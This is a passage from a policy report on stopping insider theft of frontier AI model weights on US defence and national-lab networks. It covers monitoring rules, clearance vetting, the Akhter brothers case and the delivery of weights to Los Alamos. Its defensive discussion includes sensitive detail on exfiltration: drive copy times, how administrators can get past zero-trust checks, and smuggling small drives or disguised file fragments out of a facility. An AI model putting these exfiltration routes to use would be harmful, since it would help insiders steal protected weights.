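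Budget papers are consistent with this. A summary in HigherGov's *Insider Threat* places fiscal year 2025 monitoring improvements under the existing insider threat centre, and another HigherGov summary describes a separate Navy programme with its own monitoring software. The department probably dropped the office or gave its duties to existing bodies, though it could have set the office up quietly under another name. The department may have had a similar idea before, since the 2024 instruction cancels a 2017 memo establishing an "Insider Threat Enterprise Program Management Office".

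The outcome matters for administrators who work across organisations, such as a contractor who maintains servers for several commands. DVIDS, the military's media service, has reported that the insider threat centre's case system serves 43 hubs and programmes within the department. Under the instruction, a hub that notices something suspicious must inform the person's home hub. That works if one hub can recognise the behaviour as suspicious on its own, but a pattern that only shows up across several networks is easier to miss.

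### What the 2024 instruction requires on classified networks

Defense Department Instruction 5205.16, which took effect on December 20, 2024, requires user activity monitoring on all of the department's classified systems and on contractors' classified systems that the government has authorised under its industrial security programme. The technical standard comes from a national directive, CNSSD 504. The instruction has no separate rules for privileged users, so administrators fall under the same general requirement as other users.

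Administrators often run the software that monitors them, and one provision of the instruction helps with this. It gives a component's insider threat programme control of the monitoring tools, including their configuration, and the programme only has to consult the chief information officer. On paper, then, the IT department does not decide what the tools record about its own staff. But the insider threat programme still needs technicians, and Laatsch was one of them at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

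The rules are looser on unclassified systems, where components monitor according to their own priorities and assessment of risk. The instruction absorbs and cancels a memo of August 29, 2023 titled "Stand-down of the Non-Secure Internet Protocol Router User Activity Monitoring Program". The department therefore appears to have halted a monitoring programme on that network, its main unclassified one, two months after Austin ordered stronger monitoring. An administrator of a model at Impact Level 5, which is unclassified, may work under less surveillance than one at Level 6, even if both can reach the same developer's weights.

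Monitoring data is also easier to collect than to interpret. Nextgov's opinion article *From trusted insider to threat* (2025) notes that the national directive encourages, but does not require, agencies to feed this data into systems that look for warning signs, and argues that human analysts cannot keep up with large networks unaided. The criticism is fair for administrators in particular, as Snowden's routine bulk transfers showed. Software would have to learn what each administrator's job involves before its alerts were of much use.

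The instruction applies only within the Defense Department. Los Alamos belongs to the Energy Department, so administering Venado does not by itself bring someone under the instruction, although national rules for classified systems apply there too. Neither set of rules covers a bank that keeps weights on its own server.

### What the July 2026 memorandum orders

Directive-type Memorandum 26-003 covers cybersecurity service providers, its term for the organisations that defend the department's networks. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, issued it on July 28, 2026, and it expires two years later. *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum sets minimum standards for certifying these providers and requires systems across the department to have a provider.

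A provider must continuously monitor its customers' internet connections, the edges of each internal network and the individual machines. It has up to 72 hours to triage an incident and 24 hours to report it to US Cyber Command. The requirement covers cloud systems, intelligence networks and AI systems, and local officials cannot waive it.

A server that runs a frontier model for the department should therefore have a certified provider monitoring it. If the provider's staff are separate from the people who administer the server, they provide an independent check on the host, which Snowden's colleagues never had. But the requirements in Edwards's summary concern detection and response, and none limits who may hold administrator rights. They also add another group with deep access. GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, counted almost 440 organisations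 with about 61,000 staff and over 9,500 contractors conducting cyberspace operations for the department. Only some of these people are administrators or network defenders.

The time limits are better suited to investigating a theft than to stopping one. An ordinary portable solid-state drive can copy data at 500 megabytes per second, which is fast enough to copy a 1.5-terabyte weights file in 50 minutes. A provider could look at the alert two days after the drive had left the building and still meet the 72-hour limit.

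### Which controls restrict an administrator, and which only record

Monitoring deters people who expect to face consequences, but it does little against someone who plans to be abroad by the time anyone reads the log, as Snowden was. The table sorts the main controls by whether they can stop an administrator from copying weights.

| Control | Effect on the administrator | Restricts or records | Main weakness |
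|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | No rights to the weights unless the job needs them | Restricts | Somebody's job does need them |
| Time-limited rights | Rights lapse when a task ends | Restricts | A copy can happen during an approved task |
| Separate administrator account | Special powers work only from a second login | Mostly records | The administrator has both logins |
| Two-person control | A colleague must approve or take part | Restricts | The colleague may collude or not pay attention |
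| User activity monitoring | Actions go into a log and may raise an alert | Records | The alert may come after the copy |
| Zero trust | The system checks every request for data | Both | Some administrators work beneath the checks |

Separate administrative accounts protect mainly against outsiders. An administrator who reads email from an ordinary account exposes only that account to a malicious attachment. If the administrator is the threat, the benefit is a clearer record, since any use of the administrative account stands out. Shared accounts make the record less clear, because the log shows only which account was used, not who used it. FedScoop reported that an audit of US Customs and Border Protection, which is outside the Defense Department, found that all of the agency's more than 76,000 network users had access to one highly privileged account.

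Of the controls in the table, only least privilege and user activity monitoring appear in the April 2023 memo or the 2024 instruction. Neither document mentions time-limited rights, two-person control or separate administrator accounts, though more detailed technical standards or a unit's own procedures may require them. A host could combine time-limited rights with two-person control by giving no administrator standing access to the weights and granting two hours of access when a new version arrives, if a second person approves the request.

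Logs also need protection from administrators. At its highest maturity level, a May 2026 White House memo on federal agency logging makes access to logs temporary and requires two approvals to retire them, according to GuidePoint Security's *OMB M-26-14*. The memo also drops earlier requirements to keep huge volumes of logs, which most agencies had found neither feasible nor worth the cost, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). The memo may not apply to classified networks, which usually follow separate rules. Keeping less data could still hinder insider cases, because investigators often have to look back a year or more.

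### Would zero trust have stopped Teixeira?

Zero trust is an approach to network security in which a system checks each request for data, even from people who have already logged in. The department's 2022 strategy set a deadline of the end of fiscal year 2027, now about ten months away, for reaching a first target level. The department requested more than $977 million for the transition in fiscal year 2025, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *DOD requests additional budget for cyber operations in fiscal year 2025*. It is unclear from public documents how far the transition has progressed on classified networks.

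Soon after the leak, a Breaking Defense article argued that zero trust might not have stopped it. One expert quoted in the article said that people talked a lot about securing facilities and networks and less about "how do we watch and make sure it's staying that way". The sceptics have a good case, because Teixeira was who he said he was and had a valid account, so an identity check would have let him through. He then carried the material out on paper or in his head, which no network check could detect.

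A fuller version of zero trust checks a person's identity and also whether that person should open a particular document. The senior official who briefed reporters in 2023 described something similar, a "digital passport" with the credentials needed to view a file. A system that enforced the Air Force Inspector General's distinction between maintaining a network and reading the intelligence on it would have stopped Teixeira from opening or printing the documents, so he could not have photographed them.

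The reply is convincing in Teixeira's case, provided that somebody has labelled the documents and defined the roles correctly. It works less well for administrators with more power. An identity administrator may be able to add the missing credential to an account. Storage and virtualisation staff can bypass the checks, for instance by copying the whole virtual disk that holds a file without ever requesting the file. Weights are easier to protect this way than intelligence reports, because a host needs to label only a few files and can keep the list of authorised readers very short. But the staff who can bypass the checks are largely the same people who can reach the weights on an unprotected server, so zero trust alone does not solve the hardest part of the problem.

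### What audits of privileged users have found

Some of the most detailed public evidence about administrators on the department's classified networks predates the reforms. In 2018 the Inspector General's office examined privileged users of JWICS in the Army's Intelligence and Security Command. It told the command to correct its records, check that every privileged user still needed their rights and promptly revoke the rights of those who did not. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup to DODIG-2018-068* (2019) found that the command's response had not improved its controls. The command then agreed to review its privileged users every quarter, which existing rules already required.

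That resembles what happened at the NSA, where the number of privileged users rose again after an initial cut. Removing old rights once is fairly easy, but keeping the number down requires someone to review the list every few months and remove access even when it annoys colleagues.

An audit of Advana, the department's central data platform, suggests that the paperwork for access is still poor. The office in charge had granted access to 26 of 29 privileged users without accurate and complete request forms, and it did not properly manage their access afterwards, MeriTalk reported. All 26 may have had good reasons for their access, but the forms did not establish this. Components must also use Advana to report how well their insider threat programmes are working. The department is now replacing its decades-old paper access request form with a new process, according to the website of its chief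 information officer (DoW CIO). This should produce tidier records, but better records alone do not reduce excessive access.

More recent findings concern security in general. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) recommended that the headquarters defending the department's networks find a way to ensure that components carry out agreed fixes, and hold the responsible officials to account when they don't. *Pentagon personnel breach — undetected for months — renews cyber standard scrutiny* (DiMolfetta, October 2026) reported that unauthorised users had been able to see sensitive personnel records for about nine months before anyone noticed. That case is not about administrators, but nine months is a long time for a breach to go unnoticed in a department that has made monitoring a priority.

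No public audit since 2023 appears to have tested whether administrators on classified networks hold fewer rights than they did before Teixeira's arrest. The Inspector General's *Review of DoD OIG-Issued Reports Related to Protecting Classified Information* (2023) draws lessons from ten years of reports containing 690 recommendations, but the review is classified and the office has published only a notice of it. Internal audits may also exist. A developer that can't read these documents has to rely on what the department tells it privately when deciding whether to place weights on one of these networks.

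### Do the rules mention model weights?

No published Defense Department rule appears to specifically require keeping model weights from administrators. The 2024 instruction does not mention model weights. The July 2026 memorandum covers AI systems, but its purpose is to give each one a certified defender.

A host could apply the existing principles to weights without a new rule, because least privilege works for any file. But the department's rules are about who needs access to classified information. The weights of a commercial model that its developer trained elsewhere are valuable for other reasons, and it is unclear whether they count as classified information in their own right. A unit could therefore follow the rules carefully and guard the documents that analysts feed into a model, but still let any administrator back up or move the model like ordinary software. A developer that wants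 stricter treatment would have to ask for it in its contract.

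## How well does clearance vetting screen IT contractors?

Clearance vetting is fairly good at finding IT contractors with criminal convictions, bad debts or undeclared foreign ties, if someone orders the checks, but it is poor at identifying people with clean records who later decide to copy files. Hosts still depend on it because an administrator of an ordinary server faces few technical barriers. The evidence concerns classified information and government databases, so it applies to model weights only by analogy.

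### How a contractor's administrator gets a clearance

A person can apply for a US security clearance only if an agency or a cleared contractor sponsors them for a job that requires one. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) grants a facility clearance to a company once it determines that the company may handle classified information. The company must then run its own insider threat programme.

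The administrator fills in an electronic questionnaire, and the sponsoring agency decides which type of investigation the job requires. Automated record checks begin, and investigators do fieldwork. DCSA conducts 95% of all federal background investigations, according to its *Personnel Vetting*. Adjudicators then decide from the findings whether the person is eligible. An agency can skip much of this through reciprocity, which means accepting a clearance that another agency granted earlier.

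Since March 2018 the government has been overhauling the process under the Trusted Workforce 2.0 programme. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) describes the programme as a response to slow investigations, backlogs and inconsistent practices. The programme sorts jobs into three tiers. A Secret clearance needs a moderate-tier investigation, while Top Secret clearance and access to Sensitive Compartmented Information need a high-tier one.

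How deeply an administrator is investigated depends on the sensitivity of the host's data and of the job. The value of the weights is not considered separately. The same model could therefore run on a Secret network under moderately vetted administrators and on a Top Secret network under more thoroughly vetted ones. At Impact Level 5, where the data is unclassified, an administrator may have no clearance.

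### What continuous vetting checks, and what an alert triggers

The Defense Department used to recheck clearance holders every five to ten years, so a disqualifying arrest could go unnoticed for years. Trusted Workforce 2.0 replaces those rechecks with continuous vetting, in which software searches databases for as long as a person remains eligible. In Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* (2021), William Lietzau, then DCSA's director, listed the main sources as criminal checks, suspicious financial transactions, counterterrorism databases, international travel and credit reports. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* also lists public records.

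DCSA can learn of arrests through an FBI service called Rap Back. An ordinary criminal history check shows a person's record on a single day, but Rap Back sends a notice whenever the FBI receives a new record about an enrolled person, as ClearanceJobs' *Continuous Vetting Rap Back Program Update* explains. According to DCSA's *Agency News*, the agency began extending Rap Back from a pilot group of contractors to the wider industry only in February 2026.

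When DCSA staff receive an alert, they first check whether it is valid and serious enough to pursue. Investigators and adjudicators then gather facts. They may work with the person to resolve the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*.

The employer's role is less clear. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that LaToya Coleman of the contractor MANTECH urged DCSA to involve facility security officers in resolving alerts. These officers are the contractor employees responsible for following the security rules. Her request suggests that DCSA often resolves alerts without much input from them. A developer whose weights are on the machine has no evident role in the process.

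Almost all these records describe what a person does away from a work computer. Copying a weights file at work doesn't change an administrator's credit report or police record. User activity monitoring, a separate system with its own staff, is meant to record that conduct.

Continuous vetting can also miss attempts to recruit an honest employee as a spy. In January 2026 DCSA reported that foreign intelligence services increasingly use résumés and job solicitations to steal technology from cleared companies. A message from a fake recruiter leaves no criminal or financial record, so DCSA will probably learn of it only if the employee or a colleague reports it.

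### Enrolment, and the computer systems behind it

*All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (Federal Times, October 2021) put the number of Defense Department clearance holders at roughly 4 million. That count is five years old, and even a current official total should be treated with caution. GAO examined 305 clearance statistics that seven agencies reported for one quarter of fiscal year 2024 and found 191 of them inaccurate or incomplete. Most of the inaccurate ones were off by half or more. The sample included data on continuous vetting, but GAO's overall rate does not show how reliable the enrolment counts are.

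The government plans to run vetting on a single platform, the National Background Investigation Services. In September 2025 GAO warned that the platform was years from completion and that the programme still depended on outdated systems, according to Biometric Update's *Pentagon's background check overhaul drags into second decade*. Meanwhile, DCSA runs continuous vetting on one system, Mirador, and security staff look up a person's status in another, the Defense Information System for Security.

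A software release on January 22, 2026 caused that second system to wrongly show some people as unenrolled from continuous vetting. DCSA announced on January 30 that it had corrected the records. The notice describes wrong entries but no halt in the checks, so the harm was probably limited to confusion and delay. Showing an unvetted administrator as enrolled would be more dangerous because nobody would have a reason to query the record.

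### What happens between employers

DCSA enrols a person in continuous vetting at the request of the company or agency that employs them, according to the recruitment-site article *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting*. This ties the checks to a job, and IT contractors change jobs often. A company may lose a contract while its administrators stay in the same roles under a new employer.

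On April 2, 2026, DCSA introduced an "unenrolled" status for people who lose their affiliation with a sponsoring security office. Ending their checks is reasonable once they no longer have access to anything secret. The risk arises when they return, because they may have been arrested or suddenly gone into debt while unchecked. According to GAO, Trusted Workforce 2.0 requires a new initial decision for people who have been away from government for more than five years, which implies a less demanding process for those who return sooner. A host that rehires an administrator should therefore confirm enrolment and ask for the results of record checks covering the gap.

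People who move without a gap can face a different problem. Coleman said that unresolved alerts had delayed employees moving to new positions or programmes. The delay is sensible if the alert is serious, but it protects only the new programme if an administrator keeps the old job and all its system rights in the meantime.

Subcontracting makes both problems harder to see. A developer may know which large contractor runs a data center without knowing which smaller firm employs the night shift. That firm has to keep its enrolments current and report bad news about its own staff, even though it may lose the contract by doing so.

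### How closely DCSA inspects the contractors

Since so much depends on the employer, the quality of contractors' security programmes matters as much as the databases. DCSA completed 4,634 security reviews of contractor facilities in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO. At that pace, reviewing all of the more than 12,500 cleared facilities it oversees would take about two years and eight months. Defense Department guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. DCSA officials told GAO that for each year of delay they had found 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities.

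During the year, 815 security violations were open at some point, most of them involving classified information spilling onto unclassified systems. Contractors reported most of these themselves. At the end of September 2025, DCSA also had 1,032 open vulnerabilities, which are exploitable weaknesses in contractors' programmes. Of these, 162 concerned decisions about access, a category that includes need to know and accurate records of who has access. Another 137 concerned reporting failures, such as not properly reporting adverse information about employees.

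DCSA finds vulnerabilities mainly by reviewing facilities, and it did not review most of the 12,500 facilities that year. Those low numbers are therefore better evidence of how few facilities it reviews than of how well contractors behave. The categories also don't separate IT administrators from other cleared staff.

Companies that supply administrators to government sites may receive the least oversight. DCSA classes a contractor as "access elsewhere" if it keeps no classified material on its own premises and its staff work with such material at a government site or another contractor's. A firm that sends technicians to a military data center would qualify. DCSA treats these facilities as lower risk and has assigned about 5,000 of them to a national oversight center, which had 11 civil servants and 47 contractors in June 2025. The center conducted 100 remote reviews in fiscal year 2025,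 and DCSA planned 800 to 1,200 for the following year.

In all 12 focus groups that GAO held with DCSA's regional staff, participants criticised the centre, for reasons including too few staff and little effect on risk. The low rating is a poor fit for administrators, because a technician who controls a server holding frontier weights is just as dangerous when the employer's own office holds no secrets. The rating makes sense for protecting paper documents, since such an office needs little guarding.

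DCSA told the Pentagon in 2023 that it had the resources to carry out required oversight of only 25 to 30% of cleared industry, and proposed three ways to expand. By September 2025 the Pentagon had adopted none of them, though it agreed with GAO's recommendation to draw up a plan for the staff shortage.

### The Akhter brothers

In 2015 the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter pleaded guilty to conspiring to break into government computers, among other crimes. Sohaib had been an IT support contractor at the State Department, where he took passport and visa information. According to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), the brothers had also planned to install a remote-access device there. A judge sentenced Muneeb to three years and three months in prison and Sohaib to two years.

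Opexus, which supplies software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosts data for some of them, later hired both brothers, Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024. In CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, the company said that it had run seven-year background checks on both. Counted from Muneeb's hiring, seven years went back to October 2016, a year after his sentencing. CyberScoop pointed out that anyone could have found the earlier crimes by searching for the brothers' names online.

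Opexus has since lengthened its standard background check to ten years. A ten-year check in 2023 would have found the convictions, but one run today goes back only to December 2016 and would miss them.

The government itself seems to have done no vetting for most of this time. Sohaib said that Opexus hired him on the understanding that certain clearances would come through, and that it kept moving him between tasks because they never did. When Opexus wanted him to work with the inspector general's office of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, that agency required a background check, found the criminal records and warned the company. By then, Sohaib had been at Opexus for almost 11 months, and Muneeb for 16.

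The case therefore shows a bigger problem with the coverage of government vetting than with its accuracy, since an official check found the convictions once somebody ordered one. Opexus held a federal authorisation for cloud services, but this did not make up for the missing check. The authorisation requires a contractor to have personnel screening policies, as the Senate HELP Committee (2026) noted in a letter to the company, and Opexus did screen the brothers, but its screening did not go back far enough.

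Opexus fired Muneeb and Sohaib in an online meeting on February 18, 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the company cut off Sohaib's access at about 4:50 p.m. but left Muneeb's open, and Muneeb deleted about 96 databases of government information between 4:56 and 5:52. He asked an AI tool how to clear the logs. That evening he copied about 1,805 files from his work laptop to a USB drive in six minutes.

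Muneeb pleaded guilty on April 15, 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. The department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion* reports that a jury convicted Sohaib in May of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. It gives his sentencing date as September 9 and the maximum penalty as 21 years in prison. The department's page on the case, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing for December 16, 2026 without identifying which brother it is for.

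For a host with model weights, copying is a greater danger than deletion, because the developer keeps the original. Remote access would have made copying slow. A 1.5-terabyte weights file takes about 33 hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, far longer than the hour in which Muneeb deleted the databases. A dismissed administrator still in the server room could have copied it to a portable drive in 50 minutes. Hosts should end all of a person's access before the dismissal meeting, however good the vetting was.

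### Why most alarms point at honest people

Suppose that 100,000 administrators have access to valuable weights and 5 of them intend to steal a copy. Suppose also that a screening system flags 80% of the malicious administrators and 1% of the honest ones. These numbers are invented, and 80% is probably too high for a system that cannot monitor what people do at work.

The system flags 4 of the 5 thieves and 1% of the 99,995 honest administrators, or about 1,000 people. Although the system sounds accurate, only 4 of the roughly 1,004 people flagged, or about 0.4%, are thieves.

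Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Honest people outnumber thieves by about 20,000 to one, so even if vetting catches most thieves and wrongly flags only a small share of honest people, it flags far more honest people than thieves. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Version of the invented example | Malicious people flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged people who are malicious |
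|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | About 1,000 | 0.4% |
| The system catches every malicious person | 5 | About 1,000 | 0.5% |
| The system flags only 0.1% of honest people | 4 | About 100 | 3.8% |
| There are 50 malicious people | 40 | About 1,000 | 3.8% |
| A second, independent check with the same error rates screens everyone flagged | 3.2 on average | About 10 | 24% |

Catching more thieves barely improves the odds that an alarm is right. Adding a second check helps most, but it clears some thieves the first one flagged. The first check alone catches 80% of thieves, and the two together catch 64%. The second check also has to use independent evidence, such as a record of what the person did on the network, because a second look at the same credit report adds little. This is a good reason to combine vetting with monitoring.

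An alert about an honest person can be accurate, since the person may really have the debt or arrest shown in the database. But most people in debt never steal from their employer, so investigators have to judge what the debt or arrest implies about the person's intentions, which is slow and uncertain. In a related task, according to Joyce, DCSA received over 32,000 reports of suspicious contacts in a single year and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious. Those reports were not vetting alerts, and a much larger share were serious than in the invented example, but staff still had to sort through eight to eleven reports for each serious one.

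A host cannot dismiss all 1,004 flagged administrators to remove the 4 thieves among them, and investigators may clear some of those 4. The officials who approved Teixeira's clearance had seen negative information about him. The fifth thief in the example is never flagged. Vetting is therefore not enough, and a host also needs to limit what every administrator can do, whether or not it trusts them.

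### What vetting does achieve

Supporters of continuous vetting make the narrower claim that it finds trouble years earlier than the old system did. Federal Times reported that in one 2021 case, DCSA learned an employee was wanted for attempted murder and assault five and a half years before the person's next scheduled check. Lietzau told reporters about another person, with ties to known or suspected terrorists, whose alert came eight years early and led to an arrest.

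These two cases are good examples of the kind of person databases can find, but both come from the agency that runs the programme, and neither involved an administrator stealing data. Contractors were still asking DCSA for more data on continuous vetting in September 2026, so outsiders have little evidence for judging the programme as a whole.

Early help may be the more valuable benefit for protecting weights. A DCSA official quoted by Joint Base San Antonio in 2021 called self-reporting critical and said the agency would rather hear of an incident from the person than from an alert. She said that someone who tells a security manager about a problem would most likely get help before it became a threat. Debt is one of the few warning signs that continuous vetting can detect, and helping an administrator with it removes one means by which a foreign intelligence service could pressure them.

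The system also gives people a reason to come forward, since an administrator who expects an alert anyway gains little by hiding an arrest. Nobody knows how many thefts this deters, because a theft that somebody decided against leaves no record. The deterrent also depends on trust in the security office. Teixeira's superiors held back what they knew partly because they feared an overreaction, and an administrator who expects to lose a clearance over an honest admission has the same reason to keep quiet.

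## How do weights get onto a classified network, and what stops them leaving?

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed guards, brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, for use on the Venado supercomputer. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026, is the source of this account. No other delivery of frontier weights to a classified site has been publicly described.

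The laboratory has confirmed the deal but not Vox's account of the briefcases. In its January announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said it would install OpenAI's o-series models on Venado and move the machine to a classified network. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* added that it would work with Microsoft on the deployment, so a third organisation may have been involved. In its August statement, the laboratory said that o3 was running but did not mention couriers, guards or cases. Vox gives no source for its account. Its reporter describes visiting in January 2026, eight months after the events in question, so he was probably relying on someone else's memory.

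It is also unclear whether the weights were installed before or after Venado joined the classified network. Vox reports that scientists used the model for a wide range of research before Venado moved to a secure network in August. But Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), dated May 8, already describes the machine as moving. If Vox is right about the order, the weights spent about three months on a less protected system, and then the whole supercomputer changed networks with the weights still on it.

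Guards and locked cases protect the weights in transit but offer no protection against the host's administrators, who take control once someone plugs in the drives.

### From the briefcase to the server

Neither Vox nor the laboratory describes what happened between the arrival of the cases and the first use of the model. Ordinary practice for bringing software onto a classified network suggests roughly this sequence:

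1. The developer copies the weights to drives, seals them and records the serial numbers. Everyone who takes custody signs for them.
2. The host's staff connect the drives to an isolated computer and scan them for malware.
3. They check that the file is identical to the one the developer sent.
4. A data transfer agent carries the file across by hand, or a cross-domain solution passes it between the networks.
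5. Administrators copy the file to storage and load the model.
6. The host locks up or destroys the delivery drives.

The malware scan is meant to prevent incidents like the one in 2008, when an infected flash drive in a military laptop started an outbreak that reached classified US networks. A scanner is of limited use on weights, though, because it looks for known malicious code and the file is mostly numbers. The file format matters more. Some older formats, such as Python's pickle, can carry instructions that the computer runs when it loads the file. A newer format, safetensors, holds only numbers and labels, and a host can refuse anything else. A malware scan also won't detect a model that somebody has trained to misbehave.

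For the third step, the host uses a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, and changing a single weight produces a completely different result. The developer calculates the hash before shipping, and the host recalculates it on arrival. The developer has to send the expected value separately from the drives, since anyone able to swap the file could also swap a hash sent with it. A digital signature avoids that problem because the host can check it against a key it already holds. A match proves only that the host has the developer's file, not that the model is safe to use.

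The choice in the fourth step affects how many people handle a copy. A data transfer agent has permission to use removable media and temporarily has physical possession of the complete model. Giving many people both is risky, but the NSA's trouble in keeping down its number of agents suggests that hosts will do so. Encrypting the drives and sending the key separately would help until the host has to decrypt the model.

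A cross-domain solution requires fewer people to handle the transfer. For incoming data, it can include a data diode, typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so that nothing can travel back. The sender therefore cannot confirm that the data arrived intact, which is another reason to check the hash on the receiving side. Administrators still manage the device and the storage on both sides of it.

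A drive used to deliver the weights generally becomes classified once it is connected to a classified computer, unless the host can show that nothing could have been written to it. The courier therefore usually can't take it back. If the host keeps it in a safe, it remains a complete copy of the weights that network monitoring doesn't cover. It would be better to destroy the drive in front of two witnesses, one of them from the developer. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* promises cleared engineers to help the government with its classified deployment, and one of them could be the developer's witness.

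### When new models arrive every few weeks

A guarded delivery is manageable once a year, but in a January memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of War's AI office to arrange deliveries so that the latest models are in use within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). He also made this a primary criterion for buying models.

The memo doesn't apply to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which belongs to the Energy Department, but the laboratory's experience with Venado, its classified machine, shows how demanding the target is. OpenAI released o3 in mid-April 2025, and the weights reached the laboratory within weeks. Los Alamos didn't announce that the model was running on Venado until August 28, more than four months after the release.

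Using several suppliers increases the number of deliveries. Suppose only four of the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements supply their own models, each releases a new one every two months, and every model goes to one Secret and one Top Secret network. That makes 48 deliveries a year, or almost one a week. Each may leave behind a delivery drive, a copy on the scanning computer and an old version that is no longer needed.

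At that pace, hosts will probably prefer cross-domain solutions to couriers. Fewer people would then carry drives, but multi-terabyte transfers would become routine, making an administrator's unauthorised transfer harder to notice. Monitoring who reads the weights file can still work if the developer announces each delivery and the host records in advance which machines should read the new file and when.

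The memo also puts pressure on the people who enforce the rules. It creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, and it lists security authorisations among the possible "blockers". Many of the detailed rules on scanning, transfer agents and removable media come from policy and technical standards rather than statute, so the board could presumably waive some of them. There is no public evidence that it has done so. Some impatience is reasonable, because a four-month wait leaves analysts with an outdated model and doesn't by itself make the weights safer.

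Another provision may reduce what developers can see. The Department of War told its programme managers to require modular systems whose parts a third party can integrate without the main contractor's support. This makes it easier to replace one company's model with another's. It could also mean that a firm that has no contract with the developer installs, moves and deletes the developer's weights.

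### The ways out

In 2010 the Army analyst Chelsea Manning copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a Secret-level network onto rewritable discs, labelling at least one as music. The military then restricted writing to removable media on that network. A host can switch off the USB ports on ordinary computers, allow only registered drives on the rest, and limit copying to a few stations that transfer agents use.

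Disabled ports and bans on removable media restrict ordinary users more effectively than administrators, because someone who manages the computers' settings may be able to turn a port back on. Technicians also have to remove and replace server drives, so a ban on removable media can't fully cover the server room. Locking the racks and requiring a second person to be present are more useful there than a software setting.

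A diode that brings weights in cannot carry them out. But hosts need to send some material to less classified networks, and it goes through a separate channel where software and human reviewers look for secrets. Although a reviewer can read a report, nobody can read a trillion numbers and confirm that they contain nothing classified. An administrator could also encrypt or rename a piece of the weights file so that it no longer looks like weights.

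The solution is to define what may leave the network instead of trying to detect weights. If the channel accepts only short documents in formats that a reviewer can open and read, it will block a weights file however the thief disguises it. Someone could still hide small pieces of the weights inside permitted pictures or documents, but to move a terabyte in one-megabyte pieces they would have to get a million files through the channel.

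Guards at the exit are the last chance to catch a drive. Some solid-state drives are about the size of a stick of gum and hold several terabytes. Laatsch carried folded paper out of the Defense Intelligence Agency in his socks, where a drive that small would also fit. A metal detector has a reasonable chance of finding it. Occasional bag searches are much less likely to, although they may deter someone who isn't sure when the next one will be.

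Hosts can also keep spare copies offline. At Los Alamos, the director of high-performance computing showed Vox's reporter a library where a robot fetches and reads magnetic tapes. The tapes hold nuclear data too sensitive for an accessible network. Backup copies of weights could be kept the same way, with each retrieval logged, but the working copy has to stay on the machine.

### How long a copy takes

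A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, or parameters, each taking up one byte, would be a one-terabyte file. The time needed to copy it is its size, 8 trillion bits, divided by the speed of the connection.

| Route for the copy | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|
| Network link at 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| Network link at 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| Network link at 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
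| Network link at 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| Drive writing 1 gigabyte per second | 17 minutes |

Transfer time is proportional to file size, so a model with 3 trillion parameters would take three times as long. Quantising the weights to four bits would halve the time.

Slowing the outgoing connection from 1 gigabit to 10 megabits per second increases the time needed to send out the weights from about two hours to nine days, which gives the host time to notice. It doesn't slow someone who connects a drive directly to the server, because the data never crosses the outgoing connection. Copying the weights to a drive takes 17 minutes, which is shorter than many maintenance visits.

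### Limits on outgoing bandwidth

Developers use such limits on their own systems. When Anthropic adopted its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, it announced that it was limiting how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. It did not disclose the limit. Anthropic reasoned, as RAND had, that the size of the weights helps the defender. A year earlier, RAND had recommended physical limits on bandwidth, which are stronger because an administrator can't lift them by changing a setting.

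One way to choose the rate is to make copying the weights take longer than the model stays valuable. At 1 megabit per second, stealing the hypothetical terabyte would take about three months, the lag that Raschka measured. This limit is almost practical because the model's legitimate text output is small. English text needs about four bytes per token, so a user receiving 50 tokens per second uses 1,600 bits per second. A 1-megabit link could therefore serve about 600 such users at once without compression. Pictures, large code files and agents that exchange data with other systems would need far more.

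On a classified network, a host would need to put the slow link between the servers that hold the weights and the rest of its own network. There is no internet connection to slow down, and an administrator who can copy the weights at full speed to an ordinary workstation can look for a usable port there, much as Snowden did with documents. With the slow link in place, only people who can enter the server room could copy the weights quickly, and they are a much smaller group. Updates would have to come in through a separate fast one-way link, because each new model would take three months to install over the slow one.

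No host is publicly known to limit outgoing bandwidth to protect weights. Some may do it without disclosing it, or a developer may require it by contract. The Intercept sued to obtain more than 400 pages of the Pentagon's contract papers with four AI companies, but many pages are heavily redacted and only one of the contracts reflects a deployment on classified networks.

### Why fine-tuned weights may never go back

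Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, for instance to handle an agency's subject better. Government hosts have plenty of data that developers can't get elsewhere. Vox describes the records of more than 1,000 US nuclear tests as training data for AI at Los Alamos, but does not say that anyone has fine-tuned o3 on them.

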